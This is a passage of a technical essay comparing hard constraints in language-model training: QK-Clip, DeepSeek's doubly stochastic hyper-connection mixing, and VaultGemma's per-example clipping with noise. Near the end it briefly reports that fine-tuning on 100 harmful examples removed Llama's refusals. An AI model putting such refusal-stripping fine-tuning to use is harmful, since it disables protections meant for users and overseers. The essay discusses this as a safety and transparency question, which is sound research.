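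A threshold of 100 is not necessary for every model. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured logits of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that works well. Between 26 and 28 of its heads exceeded 100. Enforcing Kimi K2's threshold on the head with the largest logit would mean multiplying the query and key matrices by 0.14, which could badly damage the model. This might not even bring the logits down to 100, because they come mostly from biases, constants that the network adds after the matrix multiplication. During fine-tuning, the largest logit stayed within 1 per cent of its original value with both AdamW and Muon, so there was no growth for QK-Clip to stop.

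### Mixing matrices in DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek constrains the mixing matrix in hyper-connections and leaves the optimizer unchanged. Hyper-connections carry several vectors per token from block to block instead of one, and mix them using a small matrix $H$. Without a limit on $H$, signals can grow quickly with depth. If each mixing step enlarges them by 10 per cent, sixty steps enlarge them about 300-fold.

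*mHC* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on manifold-constrained hyper-connections, requires $H$ to be doubly stochastic, meaning that its entries are non-negative and every row and column sums to 1. Each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones, and $H$ cannot increase the combined signal's norm. The product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so this limit holds across any number of layers. This avoids the compounding that makes Lipschitz bounds for whole networks so loose, but it constrains only the mixing, not the blocks.

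The network makes $H$ doubly stochastic with the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm. It replaces every entry by its exponential to make them all positive, then repeatedly divides each column by its sum and then each row by its sum. If the exponentials are 4 and 1 in the first row and 1 and 1 in the second, the column sums are 0.90 and 1.10 after one round and 0.99 and 1.01 after two. Each further round reduces the error about ninefold. The limit has 2/3 on the diagonal and 1/3 elsewhere.

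This constraint applies to a matrix that the network computes for each token, not to a stored weight matrix. According to *TBP-mHC* (2026), a learned matrix of size $nC \times n^2$ produces $H$ from $n$ streams of $C$ numbers each. With four streams of 4,096 numbers, it uses 262,144 weights to produce 16 numbers. The optimizer can change those weights freely because Sinkhorn–Knopp acts on their output. DeepSeek thus enforces the limit through parameterization, and no weight update can break it, apart from the error introduced by stopping the algorithm early.

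mHC runs 20 rounds, which *oHC* (2026) notes do not satisfy the constraint exactly. The error is sometimes visible. If the 4 in the example is $e^{10}$ instead, the column sums are still 0.977 and 1.023 after 20 rounds. This is mostly harmless if the last operation normalizes the rows, because each new stream is then still an exact average of the old ones. With four streams, mixing can at most double the length of the combined signal, however many layers there are, and the same bound applies to the gradient on its way back.

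Twenty rounds on a four-by-four matrix take roughly 1,100 operations, compared with 34 million for passing one token through a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Memory is more of a concern, because the backward pass needs the intermediate results of every round. In a test with an image model, *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks* (2026) reports 72 gigabytes of memory use with 20 rounds and attributes the increase mainly to storing these results. A developer could recompute them instead, which would mean repeating those few operations. The same paper enforces the constraint by a different method and reports slightly better image classification.

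*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the DeepSeek-V4 series uses mHC to keep signals stable across layers. A leading model can therefore be trained with this constraint. How much the constraint contributed is unclear, since DeepSeek-V4 differs from earlier DeepSeek models in other ways too.

### Clipping every example in VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of Google's Gemma language model trained with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one training example barely changes the probability of any outcome of training. The model has about a billion weights, a thousandth as many as Kimi K2. According to *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), its developers used differential privacy throughout pretraining, not just in a final stage.

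The standard method, DP-SGD, clips the gradient $g_i$ of every example to a maximum length $C$ and then adds random noise:

$$\tilde g = \frac1B\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) g_i + \sigma C z\right),$$

where $B$ is now the number of examples in the batch, $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise, and $z$ contains an independent random number for each weight. With $C = 1$, a gradient of $(3, 4)$ becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$. Adding or removing one example can then change the sum by at most $C$, and the noise hides a difference of that size. Clipping alone does not give privacy, because one example could still leave a recognizable trace.

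This is a hard constraint at every step. Differential privacy still holds after any later calculation that does not use the training data again, so developers can pass $\tilde g$ to Adam, momentum or Muon without losing the guarantee. By contrast, Adam's rescaling can turn a projected gradient back towards a forbidden direction.

Clipping requires the length of each example's gradient. Storing the gradients separately would take 2 gigabytes per example for a billion weights in 16-bit precision, or 2 terabytes for 1,000 examples. The structure of linear layers offers a way round this. If an example has tokens with inputs $x_s$ and output gradients $\delta_s$, the squared length of its gradient for that layer is

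$$\Big\|\sum_s \delta_s x_s^\top\Big\|^2 = \sum_{s,t} (\delta_s^\top \delta_t)(x_s^\top x_t).$$

The computer can find the norm of each example's gradient without building the gradient itself. It then multiplies each example's loss by its clipping factor and runs the backward pass again. Since the backward pass accounts for about two-thirds of training arithmetic, repeating it can increase the total by as much as two-thirds. When the weights are sharded, processors need to exchange only one partial sum per example.

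The noise is a larger obstacle for bigger models. Its length is about $\sigma C\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ weights, while the sum of the clipped gradients from a batch of $B$ examples is at most $BC$ long. With $\sigma = 1$ and a billion weights, the noise is about $31{,}600\,C$ long, about three times the maximum length of the summed gradients from 10,000 examples. With a trillion weights, it is about $1{,}000{,}000\,C$ long. Comparing lengths overstates the damage, because much of the noise falls in directions that hardly affect the loss and averages out over many steps. Private training still needs very large batches, and the model is likely to learn less than it would without noise.

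Clipping can also change learning by itself. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* compares ordinary fine-tuning, clipping without noise, and clipping with noise on each of four small models. The other settings match within each model, so the comparison separates the effect of clipping from the effect of noise.

Unlike QK-Clip and mHC, per-example clipping with noise has a proven effect on the finished model, whose behaviour cannot depend much on any single training example. This does not guarantee safety, because the protection weakens as the number of harmful examples grows, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiment only 100 were enough to remove Llama's refusals. Differential privacy also does not rule out harmful behaviour that a model learns from many examples.

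### Limits on behaviour

None of these limits concerns refusals. A later stage of Kimi K2's training shapes its behaviour through reinforcement learning, using checkable rewards and the model's own critiques of its answers, but rewards are only a soft constraint.

These published runs therefore include no example of a hard behavioural constraint on weight updates at this scale, but a developer could be using one without disclosing it. For example, a company could test a model's refusals after every block of training and discard any block that fails. Companies have commercial reasons to keep training methods private and security reasons not to describe their safeguards in detail.

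Outsiders could judge such a constraint only if the developer published the threshold, the test behind it, how often training failed the test, and what happened to the rejected updates. A matched run without the constraint, even on a much smaller model, would help show whether the constraint preserved the refusals or they would have survived anyway.
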